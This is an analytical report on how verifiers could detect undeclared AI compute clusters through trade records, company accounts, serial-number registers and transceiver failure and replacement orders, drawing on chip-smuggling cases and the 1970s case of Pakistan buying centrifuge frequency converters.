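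Beijing's information would be least complete for a secret American government cluster. Its builders would have an obvious reason to buy from Coherent, Lumentum or another non-Chinese company, and the 350,000 modules they needed would be a small share of the world's supply. The information therefore mainly helps Beijing estimate the commercial total, which American companies already announce in part.

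### Foreign records and Chinese cooperation

Monitors could rely on foreign records because even a Chinese cluster with Chinese switches may contain American chips and Japanese lasers, and its suppliers may have foreign shareholders. Innolight raised $8 billion and Eoptolink $5 billion by listing shares in Hong Kong in 2026. A listed company has to publish its revenue, and a jump in domestic sales could prompt questions. These records already exist, and Beijing cannot easily withdraw them once foreign companies hold copies.

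But a state that prepared in advance could avoid most of these signs. It could stockpile foreign DSPs, use Chinese parts at lower speeds, or buy from Huawei, which has no listed shares. Chinese companies are barred from publishing state secrets, and their accounts often combine customers or identify them only by a letter. Foreign records could support a suspicion that more modules had stayed in China than the country's declared data centers could use, but they could not show which building contained the modules.

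That requires the records of Chinese module and switch makers, or access to the sites. China might provide these records under an agreement if the United States did the same, because each country has information about the other's supply chain. Chinese makers could report their domestic sales, and American and Japanese parts makers could report how many DSPs and lasers those companies had bought. If the Chinese makers left the example's 350,000 modules out of a domestic total of 10 million, the gap would be 3.5 percent, compared with 1.6 percent in the earlier calculation for all of Innolight's output. Waste and stock could still explain a gap of that size, so inspectors would need the right to count unused chips at the factory and visit the customers named in the sales reports.

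## Customs records and company accounts as evidence

Without inspection rights like these, a verifier has to work from existing records. Governments record goods that cross their borders, and listed companies publish accounts. The last of the five premises, that a verifier can see the purchases, depends on how detailed these records are, how soon they appear, and who can read them.

| Record | What it contains | When it appears | Who can read it |
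|---|---|---|---|
| Customs declarations | Goods, price and importer for each shipment | At the border | The customs authority |
| Customs statistics | Value, number or weight, and partner country for each tariff code | Usually one to two months later | Anyone |
| Shipment databases | Usually sender, recipient and description of the goods | Days to months later | Subscribers, for countries that release the records |
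| Company accounts | Total sales, sometimes by region or large customer | One to four months after the period ends | Anyone, if the company is listed |

The customs declaration comes closest to what a verifier needs, but only the importing country's government is sure to have it, and that government may be hiding the cluster.

### What a tariff code covers

Customs authorities classify goods by the Harmonized System (HS). The first six digits of an HS code mean the same thing in every participating country, and each country can add its own digits after them. Subheading 8517.62 covers machines that receive, convert or transmit voice, images or other data. The *Harmonized Tariff Schedule of the United States* (USITC, 2026) divides this subheading into modems, switching and routing equipment, and "other".

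U.S. Customs and Border Protection classifies optical transceivers under "other", whatever their speed. Its ruling *The tariff classification of optical transceivers from China* (2018) assigned the same ten-digit code to a 10-gigabit module and a 100-gigabit module for InfiniBand or Ethernet. Rulings under that code also cover USB adapters and vehicle-tracking devices.

Even copper cables can fall under tariff code 8517.62. Customs officers classified one importer's cables as ordinary wiring, but U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Application for Further Review of Protest No. 3901-24-131277* (2024) reversed that classification because the electronics in the plugs perform the cables' main function. The code therefore does not separate optical links from the copper cables that a builder might use to avoid them.

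A $175 million rise in a country's imports under 8517.62 could come from the transceivers for the example cluster of 100,000 accelerators, from 3,500 switches at an assumed $50,000 each, or from 8.75 million USB adapters at $20 each. The American ten-digit codes would rule out the switches, and the number of items would help rule out the adapters, but the statistics would still mix 800G modules with slower ones.

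China has a separate code for laser transceiver modules, 8517.79.50. According to Treayo's *What is the China import tariff for HS 85177950*, the code belongs to the subheading for parts, and customs officers record the goods by weight. The same module can therefore leave China under 8517.79 and enter the United States under 8517.62. A verifier comparing the two countries' six-digit totals would find a mismatch even without any smuggling.

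The Chinese customs code still covers modules of all speeds. 王洋, of the rating agency Dagong, reported in December 2025 that monthly exports under it had averaged more than 280,000 kilograms and $400 million since 2024, or about $1,400 per kilogram. If an 800G module weighs 100 grams and costs $500, its price is $5,000 per kilogram. The exports would then include about 400,000 800G modules a month if the other modules average $800 per kilogram, but only about 150,000 if they average $1,200. The difference of 250,000 modules equals the number that the example cluster needs for its switches.

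A verifier might find the order more easily by checking where exports go. The example's order is worth more than 40 percent of a month's Chinese module exports in that period, so it would stand out if it all went to a country that normally bought few modules. The builder could avoid this by spreading the deliveries over a year or sending them through a country with a large electronics industry.

A new code for modules of 800G or faster would make the statistics much more useful, and governments can create codes quickly. The US trade representative requested a separate code for switches on September 13, 2018, and it was due to take effect on September 24, according to USITC (2018). A committee first checked that there was enough trade, that customs officers could apply the code, and that the figures would raise no "disclosure concerns". This last check could block a code for fast modules if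 a country had only one large importer, because the figures would reveal that company's business. The figures would also help a verifier most in that case, but they would give only a quantity and a country, and the verifier would still have to find the buyer.

### Modules that cross several borders

China's export figures have become a poor guide to what Chinese companies sell. GMT8 Press' *The supply of key materials for upstream optics modules remains tight*, a summary of a Chinese broker's research, reports that China's optical module exports fell 15.6 percent in 2025, to CNY 37.5 billion (about $5.2 billion). World revenue from data center optics rose more than 70 percent that year, to over $19 billion, according to Cignal AI. Chinese companies' move to plants in Southeast Asia probably explains part of the difference. In December 2025, Thailand's exports of communication equipment, which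 include optical modules, were 152 percent higher than a year earlier.

The recorded country of origin can also be misleading. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *The country of origin of Octal Small Form Factor Pluggable transceiver modules* (2026) describes 800G and 1.6T modules that start as circuit boards in Malaysia. The boards go to China, where workers attach the lasers and other optics, and return to Malaysia for final assembly. The agency counts the finished modules as Malaysian because the circuit board gives the product its character. An analyst who added up each country's exports could count the same board three times on its way to the United States.

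U.S. Customs and Border Protection reached a different result for Eoptolink's modules, which the company built in China and sent to Thailand for programming, tuning and testing. In *Country of Origin; Optical Transceivers* (2025), the agency decided that they remained Chinese because the work in Thailand did not change them enough.

Rulings like these contain details that the statistics lack. The Malaysian one lists the importer, five module models, the American origin of the DSP, and a part number from the Chinese manufacturer Accelink. But the agency issues rulings only when someone asks how it will treat a product, and a builder trying to hide a cluster would not ask.

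### Shipment records and two smuggling cases

A bill of lading is a carrier's receipt for cargo and usually lists the sender, the recipient and the goods. Companies such as ImportGenius collect these receipts and customs records from several countries and sell access to them. In the United States, the public records cover cargo that arrives by ship but generally not by air, and importers can ask the government to withhold their names. China does not publish records of individual shipments.

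Air freight is a serious gap because transceivers are light and valuable. The example's 350,000 modules, at 100 grams each, would weigh 35 tonnes without packaging, so one large cargo plane could carry them.

Domestic sales leave no customs record. In one smuggling case, Hao Global arranged to buy more than 7,000 GPUs from Lenovo for about $160 million, according to The Wire China. Lenovo described the deal as a standard sale within the United States to a customer who had falsified their identity and paperwork. Only the later export could have appeared in trade data, and a smuggler has a strong incentive to mislabel it.

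Trade records have nevertheless helped journalists investigate Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Bloomberg found that Megaspeed imported at least $4.6 billion of NVIDIA hardware, containing 136,000 GPUs, between 2023 and November 2025. Bloomberg used Malaysian and Indonesian customs records compiled by Big Trade Data, according to Crypto News Navigator's *Megaspeed's Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns*. The New York Times used ImportGenius to identify the main supplier to Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary as the American branch of a Chinese company under US sanctions, according to a copy of the article in World Trade Scanner's *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*.

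The suspicion of smuggling also depends on a count that did not come from trade data. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) notes that NVIDIA had catalogued equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 GPUs at Megaspeed's sites, which leaves 50,000 unaccounted for. Megaspeed denies all the allegations, according to Thairath Online, and Epoch AI's estimate allows for the possibility that none of the missing GPUs went to China.

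The network for those GPUs would have been much less conspicuous. At 3.5 modules per GPU and $500 per module, 136,000 GPUs need about $240 million of transceivers, or 5 percent of the value of Megaspeed's imports.

In the other large case, US prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Supermicro with diverting servers to China. Supermicro itself is not a defendant. The servers allegedly went through Taiwan to Southeast Asia, where the smugglers repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them on. Singh, Freifeld and Nellis report the allegation that the defendants used hair dryers to move labels and serial numbers from real servers to dummies. The indictment cites surveillance footage of this, according to eWeek's *Super Micro Execs Charged in $2.5B Scheme to Ship Nvidia AI Servers*.

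Accurate customs records of the first delivery would have matched the false story, because the servers did go to Southeast Asia. Prosecutors also allege that the buyer could not have stored or used so many servers. A verifier could have noticed this from trade data only by knowing the size of the buyer's data centers.

Searching shipment records for product names finds only a tiny part of chip smuggling. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, identified 50 shipments of restricted NVIDIA GPUs diverted through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth $13.4 million, which corresponds to about 450 GPUs at an assumed $30,000 each. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2024 and 2025 is 466,000 smuggled chips, about 1,000 times as many.

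Epoch AI's estimate ranges from 211,000 to 1.1 million. It depends heavily on the assumption that investigators have detected about a quarter of the diverted computing power. Epoch AI based that assumption partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. But even the low end is hundreds of times what C4ADS found, and transceivers would be harder to find than GPUs because fewer people are looking for them.

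Government purchasing records occasionally include network equipment. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* lists a contract for an NVIDIA QM9700, an InfiniBand switch, at Peking University's health science center. The contract states that the switch was for medical AI. A verifier could learn a lot about universities and hospitals from such records, but a secret program would not publish its contracts.

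### What company accounts leave out

Company accounts record the purchase from the seller's side, often after a long delay. Eoptolink's audited accounts for 2025 (新易盛, *2025 年度审计报告*, 2026) are dated late April 2026. A sale in January 2025 would have taken more than 15 months to appear in them, although unaudited quarterly results come out sooner.

American accounting rules require a company to disclose when one customer provides 10 percent or more of its revenue, though it need not name the customer. The example's $175 million order would be about 15 percent of Applied Optoelectronics' expected revenue for 2026, but only about 1 percent of a year's sales at Innolight's recent rate. If Innolight followed the same rule, a customer would have to buy enough modules for nearly a million accelerators before the company had to disclose the sales.

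Revenue by region can be more informative, as with Eoptolink's small sales in China, but companies often assign a sale to the country where they send the bill. A builder in one country could have a subsidiary in another pay for the modules.

Contract manufacturers and distributors complicate the use of company accounts as much as they complicate tracing parts. If Fabrinet assembled transceivers that NVIDIA sold through a distributor, Fabrinet's accounts would include a sale to NVIDIA, and NVIDIA's would include a sale to the distributor. A privately owned distributor may not have to publish accounts.

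Advance payments can be an earlier sign of demand, because a deposit appears on the seller's balance sheet before any modules ship. 王洋 reports that large buyers sign supply agreements lasting several years, pay deposits to reserve factory capacity, and sometimes invest in the manufacturer. But the published figure usually combines many customers, and during a shortage most large buyers have a reason to pay early. A sudden increase in inventory is just as ambiguous, because it could be parts for a large order or modules the company cannot sell.

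The buyer's finances may be more useful. According to Thairath Online, Bloomberg found that Megaspeed had imported equipment worth many thousands of times its cash on hand, without explaining where the money came from. A bank would see the payments themselves. Wasil and colleagues cite a case from the early 2010s in which a bank's report of suspicious activity exposed an international bribery scheme. Such reports are more likely to expose a shell company than an established cloud company, where $175 million could easily go unnoticed in the accounts.

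### Reporting serial numbers and end users

An agreement could require the industry to report every fast transceiver, much as states already report some nuclear exports. The maker would register each transceiver's serial number and first buyer. Each reseller would report the next buyer, and the final owner would report the site. The verifier would then have the name of the end user, which customs statistics and company accounts lack.

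Existing rules and programs provide some of the necessary records and checks. In July 2025, Malaysia began requiring permits and 30 days' notice before shipment for exports of advanced American AI chips, according to Fortune (2025). Under a program called Blue Lantern, the US government checks buyers of American defense equipment before it approves a sale, before shipment and after delivery. Wasil and colleagues suggest adapting this program to AI hardware.

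Inspectors would need to check only a small sample. If 50,000 of Megaspeed's 136,000 GPUs really were missing, and an inspector had asked to see ten chosen at random from a list of serial numbers, there would have been about a 1 percent chance (0.63 to the tenth power) that all ten were present. If a builder had diverted 5 percent of a large transceiver order, a random check of 90 serial numbers would have a 99 percent chance of finding at least one module missing.

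The Supermicro case shows why inspectors could not rely on serial number stickers. Reading the serial numbers electronically would be better, but a transceiver stores its number in a small memory chip that the maker programs during production. A cheater could write the serial number of a diverted 800G module into a cheap, slow one. Inspectors would therefore also have to send data through the sampled modules at full speed.

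Paperwork would probably be the smaller cost. Goldman Sachs expects manufacturers to ship 78 million fast modules in 2026. If each changes hands three times, the industry would have to file about 234 million reports. Assuming each report costs $1, this would add about half a percent to the average module's price of $580. Registering switches instead would be far cheaper, since the example cluster needs about 100 modules for every switch, but it would not reveal modules bought separately.

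Confidentiality would be a more serious problem, because a complete register would show how fast every AI company was expanding. Companies and governments would worry about who could read it. Companies could instead keep the records themselves and give the verifier only a cryptographic fingerprint of them, which the verifier could use to detect later changes. Inspectors would then ask for the details of particular modules. This would protect commercial plans, but the verifier could no longer search the whole register for unexplained orders.

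Reports would also miss modules that were already in warehouses when the rule took effect, unless owners had to declare their stocks. A reseller or buyer could also lie, as Hao Global's did to Lenovo. NVIDIA already inspects the sites of some large orders, but Epoch AI counts as smuggled the chips from a $120 million purchase through a Chinese broker that was big enough to trigger such a visit. A company's own check that the equipment is properly installed is therefore not enough. The verifier would need inspectors who could visit the reported sites and confirm who owned the equipment. A government that refused to admit them could make the reports from its territory almost worthless.

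## Failures and replacement orders

Transceivers fail, so a large cluster needs replacements for as long as it operates. Even if a builder got the original equipment past sellers and customs officers, the replacement orders would give a verifier more chances to notice the cluster, though each would be far smaller than the original order.

### How transceivers fail

A transceiver's laser weakens with age, and heat speeds this up. Cisco's *The Critical Role of High-Quality Optics in AI Networks* (2025), a marketing paper, explains why AI clusters are hard on optics. Their racks give off 50 to 100 kilowatts of heat, and the transceivers are often on the side where the hot air leaves. Turning equipment on and off also wears out the transceivers. Faster modules have less margin for error, so dust that a slow link would tolerate can interrupt a fast one.

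A dead laser or chip leads to a purchase, but a link flap, a brief interruption in the connection, usually doesn't. Data Center Frontier lists dirty connectors, bad connections and electrical noise among the causes. *VCSEL-based CPO for Scale-Up in A.I. Datacenter. Status and Perspectives* (2026) adds dust drifting through the light path of a plug-in module. Cisco's Bill Gartner said that some large customers had lost up to 40 percent of their GPUs' efficiency to flaps, but a technician can often fix the problem by cleaning a connector or plugging a part back in.

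*From ASIC to Fleet* (2026) shows how often such simple repairs work for a network card that a large cloud company designed for its own servers. Reseating the card (taking it out and putting it back) solved the problem 63 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent for a commercial card. Two software and compatibility problems caused about 60 percent of the repairs. Excluding those problems, 0.2 to 0.9 cards failed per 1,000 servers each month, or roughly 0.2 to 1.1 percent a year.

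Flaps are far more common than permanent failures. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (Borrill, 2026) reproduces an industry projection in which each transceiver fails permanently once in 10 million hours and flaps once in 300,000. At those rates, a cluster with 250,000 transceivers would have about 220 permanent failures a year and 20 flaps a day. The projection comes from a conference slide of uncertain origin, and flap rates vary enormously. *NVIDIA Spectrum-X* simulates a network of 64,000 machines with 10 flaps a minute, or 14,400 a day. NVIDIA derived this rate from the worst periods in real clusters. A verifier could not estimate spare-part orders from such figures.

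### Network faults in training runs

Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* includes an unusually detailed record of failures in a large training run. The record covers 54 days of training on about 16,000 GPUs, during which there were 466 interruptions, 47 of them planned. The table groups the other 419 by cause.

| Cause | Interruptions |
|---|---|
| GPUs, including their memory | 268 |
| Software bugs | 54 |
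| Network switches and cables | 35 |
| Unplanned maintenance of servers | 32 |
| Network cards | 7 |
| Other | 23 |

The 35 switch and cable faults work out to about 240 a year. If all of them were transceiver failures and the cluster had 2.5 transceivers per GPU, about 0.6 percent of the transceivers failed per year. The true rate could be lower, because the category includes switches, cables and probably some link flaps. It could also be higher, because a transceiver can fail without stopping the job if the network has another path.

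Other companies attribute a similar share of failures to the network. *SHIFT* (2025) reports that Alibaba attributed 15.8 percent of training failures to the network, with 9.1 percent from network cards and 6.7 percent from optics. Microsoft's Azure cloud reported 8.3 percent for its InfiniBand clusters.

Alibaba also published failure rates for HPN, a network it described in 2024. @Scale's *Alibaba HPN* explains that the network connects 15,000 GPUs with two layers of switches in two planes, where a conventional design would need three layers. According to Borrill, 0.057 percent of the links between network cards and leaf switches failed each month, as did 0.051 percent of the leaf switches. If each GPU has one link to each plane, the full network would have about 17 link failures a month. The annual rate is about 0.7 percent per link. Each optical link has two transceivers, so if each failure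 involved only one of them, the annual rate per transceiver would be at most about 0.35 percent.

OpenAI's newer clusters can tolerate many network faults without immediate repairs. Araujo and colleagues write that operators can largely ignore flaps between switches, because MRC routes around them. Operators give failed links low priority for repair and leave faulty links in service in the meantime. During a run on 75,000 GPUs, operators rebooted four upper-layer switches. The paper describes one of these reboots in detail, and the reboot itself did not slow the job. Flaps in the transceivers at the network cards are more serious, because the GPU loses all its links at once and the job cannot continue without recovery.

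### How many fail each year

The best evidence on replacements comes from Meta's data centers, because it covers a large number of installed transceivers. *Co-Packaged Optics (CPO) Book* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2026) reports that one common type ran for an average of 550,000 hours between failures. At 8,760 hours a year, about 1.6 percent would fail annually. Meta gave a wider range of 500,000 to 1 million hours, or about 0.9 to 1.8 percent a year. If Meta counted the hours separately for each 400G port, as it did in its tests of co-packaged optics, the rate for a two-port module could be up to twice as high.

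In those tests, co-packaged optics averaged 2.6 million hours between failures, or a failure rate of 0.34 percent a year. The experiment was small, with 15 switches tested in a laboratory over 11 months. According to Converge Digest, testing totaled about 15 million hours for co-packaged optics and 2 million for plug-in modules. At the reported rates, that would mean only about six failures of co-packaged optics and two to four of plug-in modules. Meta has since accumulated more than 50 million hours on a second set of co-packaged systems, according to Converge Digest's *Optica Executive Forum* (2026). The early results still favor co-packaging, but Meta's Drew Alduino said the company needed longer tests to establish a reliable failure rate.

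The table compares these rates with others that a verifier might find. The highest is the rate that Patel and Nishball assumed in 2024 for the links between network cards and leaf switches. If each link fails once every five years on average, a cluster with 100,000 GPUs would have its first link failure after 26 minutes.

| | Average time between failures | Failures per year |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent transceiver failures, industry projection | 10 million hours | 0.09% |
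| Co-packaged optics, Meta's tests | 2.6 million hours | 0.34% |
| Card-to-switch links, Alibaba | 1.3 million hours | 0.7% |
| Transceivers in Meta's data centers | 550,000 hours | 1.6% |
| Link flaps, industry projection | 300,000 hours | 2.9% |
| Card-to-switch links, Patel and Nishball's assumption | 44,000 hours | 20% |

Patel and Nishball wanted to know how often a training job would stop, so using their figure as a replacement rate would overestimate orders many times over. A replacement rate of 1 to 2 percent fits Meta's experience, and Alibaba's figures suggest that a well-run network could have a lower rate.

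### The size of the replacement orders

The number of replacements follows from a simple formula:

yearly replacements = accelerators × modules per accelerator × annual failure rate

Patel and colleagues count 46,080 modules in a two-layer network for 18,432 GPUs, or 2.5 per GPU. At that ratio, a cluster of 100,000 accelerators would have 250,000 modules. If 1 to 2 percent failed each year, the owner would need 2,500 to 5,000 replacements a year, or about 50 to 100 a week. The earlier three-layer example, with 350,000 modules, would need 3,500 to 7,000 a year.

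| | Modules | Cost at $500 each |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 250,000 | $125 million |
| Spares bought at the start, at 5 percent | 12,500 | $6.25 million |
| Replacements per year | 2,500 to 5,000 | $1.25 to $2.5 million |

A seller would have little reason to question an order for a few thousand modules. The replacements would not stand out in market totals either, since they would be less than one in 15,000 of the fast modules that manufacturers are expected to ship in 2026. Looking only at the replacement market would not help, because declared clusters have failures too, so the hidden cluster's share of all replacements would be about the same as its share of all installed modules.

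The builder could also avoid these orders by keeping spares. Spares equal to 5 percent of the original order would last two and a half to five years, by which time the owner might want newer accelerators. Keeping spares would not look suspicious, because Patel and Nishball advise every large site to have spare parts on hand. An owner who ran out could shut down 1 percent of the cluster each year and reuse the 2,500 modules in that part. With software like OpenAI's, the owner could also leave some broken links between switches unrepaired.

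Even if a verifier found the replacement orders, they would be a poor measure of the cluster's size. Suppose someone buys 3,000 replacements a year for a network with 2.5 modules per accelerator. The cluster has 60,000 accelerators if 2 percent of its modules fail each year, but more than 340,000 if only 0.35 percent do. The verifier would also have to know that the modules were replacements and not part of a small expansion.

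With co-packaged switches, a cluster would need fewer replacement modules, but some repairs would go through fewer companies. The 100,000 plug-in modules at the network cards would remain, and 1,000 to 2,000 of them would fail each year. At the switches, technicians would replace the separate laser units, which Broadcom's switches also have, according to Converge Digest. Other faults could require removing the whole switch, according to ServeTheHome's *Broadcom CPO Reliability Testing with TH5-Bailly*, whereas a technician can replace an ordinary module in seconds. An owner who returned such a switch for repair would send it to one of a handful of manufacturers.

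### Warranty returns

A returned module is better evidence than a replacement order because the maker can trace it to its original sale. A customer who makes a warranty claim normally gives the maker or reseller the module's serial number and an address for the replacement. The maker can then compare that address with the record of the original sale. If the maker sold the module to a distributor in one country and a data center in another returns it, a verifier can ask about that data center.

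The verifier would need only a few such returns. If the owner of the 100,000-accelerator cluster sent back one failed module in a hundred, the maker would receive 25 to 50 each year. Returns would continue until the warranty expired, so the owner would have to avoid mistakes for years after hiding the original purchase. But the evidence might come late. A 100-day training run would produce about 700 to 1,400 failures, and at the same return rate only 7 to 14 modules would go back, some after the run had ended.

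A careful builder would throw away every failed module instead of returning it under warranty. In this example, that would cost at most $2.5 million a year, a trivial amount for someone with 100,000 accelerators. Warranty returns are therefore most likely to expose a company that hides a cluster from regulators but leaves maintenance to ordinary technicians or contractors. They are unlikely to expose a secret government program, especially one that buys from a domestic manufacturer.

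Returned accelerators might be more revealing. In Meta's run, GPU faults caused nearly eight times as many interruptions as switches and cables did, though not every fault required a new GPU. An owner would also be reluctant to discard a GPU that costs an assumed $30,000. But a builder with smuggled GPUs would have a strong reason not to return them to NVIDIA, and might worry less about returning a cheap transceiver bought from a reseller.

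### What makers would have to report

To use returns as evidence, a verifier would need several kinds of records from each maker:

- the serial number and model of every returned module, with the date and the reason for the return
- the name and address of whoever sent it, and the address that received the replacement
- the original buyer, and any later buyers under a system of serial-number reporting
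- failure rates for each model across all customers

Resellers and repair companies would also have to report. If a reseller collected failed modules from many customers and returned them in one box, the maker would know only the reseller's address. Replacements sent from the reseller's own stock would also hide the final customer from the maker.

An unexpected return address would be a reason to ask questions, but it wouldn't prove there was a hidden cluster, because companies resell used equipment and move it between sites. The verifier could first check whether the address belonged to a declared data center. If it didn't, the maker could search for other returns and orders from the same customer.

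The records could also reveal undeclared expansion at a known site. A site that declared 10,000 accelerators with 2.5 modules each should have 250 to 500 failures a year. If it returned 2,500 modules, it might have far more equipment than declared, or it might have received a bad batch. Failures can also come in bursts. Lockwood's *revisiting reliability in large scale machine learning research clusters* describes a Meta study in which a few machines caused many of the InfiniBand link failures during a short period in 2024. The maker's failure rates for other customers would help identify a bad batch, and the serial numbers would show whether the failed modules came from the site's declared purchases.

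## The nuclear precedent of centrifuge frequency converters

In the 1970s, Pakistan wanted to buy frequency converters, also called inverters, from the English branch of the American company Emerson Electric, and British officials had to work out what they were for. A converter supplies a motor with alternating current at a chosen frequency. Factories use converters to run machinery, but some models can also drive the gas centrifuges that enrich uranium for nuclear weapons. Converters, like network switches, only support the technology that governments most want to control, but anyone building a secret plant still has to get them from somewhere.

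### The 600-hertz threshold

A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas in a thin-walled tube, called the rotor, to separate the lighter isotope that weapons need from the heavier one. Each machine separates the gas only slightly, so a plant has thousands of them. How well a machine works depends heavily on how fast the rotor wall moves:

wall speed = π × rotor diameter × turns per second

In the simplest centrifuge motor, the rotor turns once for each cycle of the current. The wall of a rotor 10 centimeters wide would move at about 16 meters per second on a 50-hertz mains supply and at about 314 meters per second at 1,000 hertz. Ordinary motor drives do not need such high frequencies, so frequency helps distinguish centrifuge converters from most others.

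The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose 48 member governments include the United States, China and Russia, uses this difference in its two export control lists. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear facilities, publishes both lists as INFCIRC/254. The table compares the converter entries in the *NSG Part 1 Guidelines* with those in the dual-use list, which appears in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of Kazakhstan* (2019).

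| | Part 1, the "Trigger List" | Part 2, the dual-use list |
|---|---|---|
| Converters covered | Those "especially designed or prepared" for centrifuge motors | Any that can drive a motor |
| Output frequency | 600 hertz or more | 600 hertz or more |
| Frequency control | Better than 0.2 percent | Better than 0.2 percent |
| Power | No separate limit | 40 volt-amperes or more |
| Main condition for export | IAEA safeguards on all the importing country's nuclear activities, unless it is a recognized nuclear weapon state | A statement of the use and location, and a promise not to use the item for weapons or uninspected nuclear work |

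The power limit excludes very few frequency converters, since 40 volt-amperes is less than a typical incandescent bulb draws. The frequency and stability requirements account for most of the exclusions.

The dual-use list applies to frequency converters whatever the seller calls them, and its notes mention variable-speed drives, power supplies and electronic test equipment. It also covers software that would raise an uncontrolled converter's performance above the thresholds. Otherwise, a company could sell a converter locked below 600 hertz and let the buyer unlock it later.

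A builder could get around the frequency threshold with a wider rotor, since the rim of one 20 centimeters across would reach 314 meters per second at 500 hertz. But this would mean redesigning the centrifuge, and the Trigger List also covers rotor tubes from 7.5 to 65 centimeters wide.

Some centrifuge parts are easy to make from common materials. The Trigger List notes that a large quantity of these parts can itself indicate their intended use, because an enrichment plant needs so many. A verifier who counts transceivers relies on the same reasoning, but innocent buyers also order transceivers by the hundred thousand.

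### The Emerson order

In *UK Inquiry on Exports of Inverters to Pakistan*, Locke (1978) forwarded a British account of the case to a colleague at the US State Department. Britain had learned of the planned purchase in 1976. The stated user was an ordnance factory in Rawalpindi, but officials had reasons to suspect the converters were for an enrichment plant. They found no legal way to stop the export and did nothing. By March 1978 Emerson had received a second inquiry, with slightly different specifications that made British experts more suspicious.

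Locke told the British that the United States had no information about Pakistani work on centrifuges. A commercial order had therefore given Britain a clue that American intelligence still lacked two years later. The National Security Archive's *The United States and Pakistan's Quest for the Bomb* likewise reports that the CIA and the State Department discovered Pakistan's progress belatedly, in 1978.

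Frank Allaun, a member of Parliament, said the purchase had gone through a German company called TEAM, as recorded in Hansard's *HC Deb 21 July 1978 vol 954 cc454-5W* (1978). The minister replied that Britain had not controlled centrifuge equipment at the time.

Officials also misjudged a shipment that left in August 1978. They described it as a common power supply for industry and commerce, according to the archive summary *Page 9 from FCO 372113* (2023). In Hansard's *HC Deb 09 July 1979 vol 970 c39W* (1979), Allaun said the equipment had since proved relevant to Pakistan's weapons program. The new trade minister replied that he could not account for a decision by the previous government.

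On November 9, 1978, Britain began requiring export licenses for converters with an output of 600 to 2,000 hertz. By then a third of the order had reached Pakistan, according to Allaun's question in Hansard's *HC Deb 11 July 1979 vol 970 c200W* (1979). The rest was finished and still in the factory.

Britain noticed the converter order early but took about two years to act on it. It still stopped part of the delivery, because an enrichment plant takes years to build. A verifier who took two years to follow up an order for switches might act long after a 100-day training run had ended.

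### Other suppliers

Stopping Emerson would achieve little if Pakistan could buy the same converters elsewhere. British officials listed the countries that could supply the converters and proposed approaching their governments, according to *Pages 99-105 from FCO 372113* (2023). They also wanted to keep Emerson from losing the business to a foreign competitor.

*Pages 13-15 from FCO 37 /2114* (2023) describes the replies as generally encouraging, but Japan had no legal power to control converter exports at the time. The Wilson Center's *U.S. and British Combined to Delay Pakistani Nuclear Weapons Program in 1978-1981* reports that West Germany considered its controls more than adequate, although Pakistan had already bought significant dual-use equipment there. Sweden worried about how to control unlisted goods.

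The United States sent about 300 diplomatic requests to other governments over the next three years. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency credited the resulting controls with delaying Pakistan's enrichment program by two years. The agency had an interest in the campaign's success, however, and the CIA had warned in December 1978 that Pakistan might still obtain the main parts it lacked. Britain's Foreign Office recognized from the start that Pakistan already had the technology to make converters and thought delay might be the best possible outcome, according to *Pages 75-80 from FCO 372113* (2023).

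The Nuclear Suppliers Group took much longer to close the gap. Its list at the time covered only specifically nuclear equipment. The State Department's *UK Approach to Supplier Governments on Pakistan* (1978) describes Britain's concern about "gray area" items and Pakistan's "piecemeal" purchases. The group did not adopt a dual-use list until 1992. The IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), which reproduces the group's history, explains that another country had by then bought unlisted dual-use items and used them to build listed ones.

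### The Khan network

A. Q. Khan, who led Pakistan's centrifuge program, later used similar purchasing methods to supply other countries. DeLozier describes the network that helped Iran as an extension of the system Khan began in the 1970s. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, found that workshops in Europe and Southeast Asia made many of the sensitive parts for Iran and Libya, according to Dawn's *Khan network supplied N-parts made in Europe, Southeast Asia*.

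Export controls did not stop this trade in time. Albright and Hinderstein (2005), both from the institute, judged that Iran probably could not have developed centrifuge enrichment without the network. Many details emerged only after Libya gave up its weapons program. The network shows that suppliers who know what a buyer wants can make parts where export officials are not watching. We cannot tell from the cases investigators uncovered how many purchases they missed.

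Controls can still force a buyer to lie and pay more. The Wisconsin Project's *Illicit Procurement Network Used Firms in China, Portugal, and Turkey* describes a scheme to obtain an American lathe for Iran. The purchasing company told the manufacturer that the machine would stay in a warehouse in Portugal. It paid $411,300, including training and installation, while the customer behind the scheme paid about $788,000. US investigators contacted the manufacturer before delivery and seized the lathe at a New York airport in February 2016. Although this case involved a lathe rather than a frequency converter, a switch maker's records might serve the same purpose as the lathe manufacturer's did.

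### What the IAEA learns from trade

Under the Additional Protocol, which many countries have added to their basic safeguards agreements, governments report exports of listed nuclear equipment to the IAEA every quarter, including the quantity, destination and date. The IAEA can ask the importing government to confirm the details. These reports cover equipment designed for nuclear use, including centrifuge converters, but not ordinary dual-use goods, such as a high-frequency drive sold for a machine tool.

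The US Commerce Department's *Reporting requirements*, issued by BIS, also oblige companies to report certain civilian nuclear fuel-cycle work. The IAEA has invited manufacturers to share suspicious inquiries, usually with their governments' help. Even an inquiry that never leads to a sale can be useful, because it shows what someone is trying to obtain.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) gives an example of the IAEA using shipping records. Between 2002 and 2006, Syria bought large quantities of barite, a mineral that can block radiation. It told the IAEA that the barite was for hospital treatment rooms, but the shipping documents listed the purpose as acid filtration. Syria had also stopped the deliveries after a building was destroyed that the IAEA concluded was very likely a secret reactor. The records helped inspectors test Syria's explanation,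 but they did not reveal the building in time.

Trade data is a secondary source of information for the IAEA. Baker explains that its inspectors mainly track uranium and plutonium, which are rare and give off radiation. To find undeclared sites, they depend heavily on tips from national intelligence agencies, which share information voluntarily and inconsistently. The nearest equivalent in AI would be an agreement under which inspectors mainly tracked accelerators and used orders for networking equipment to look for any they had missed.

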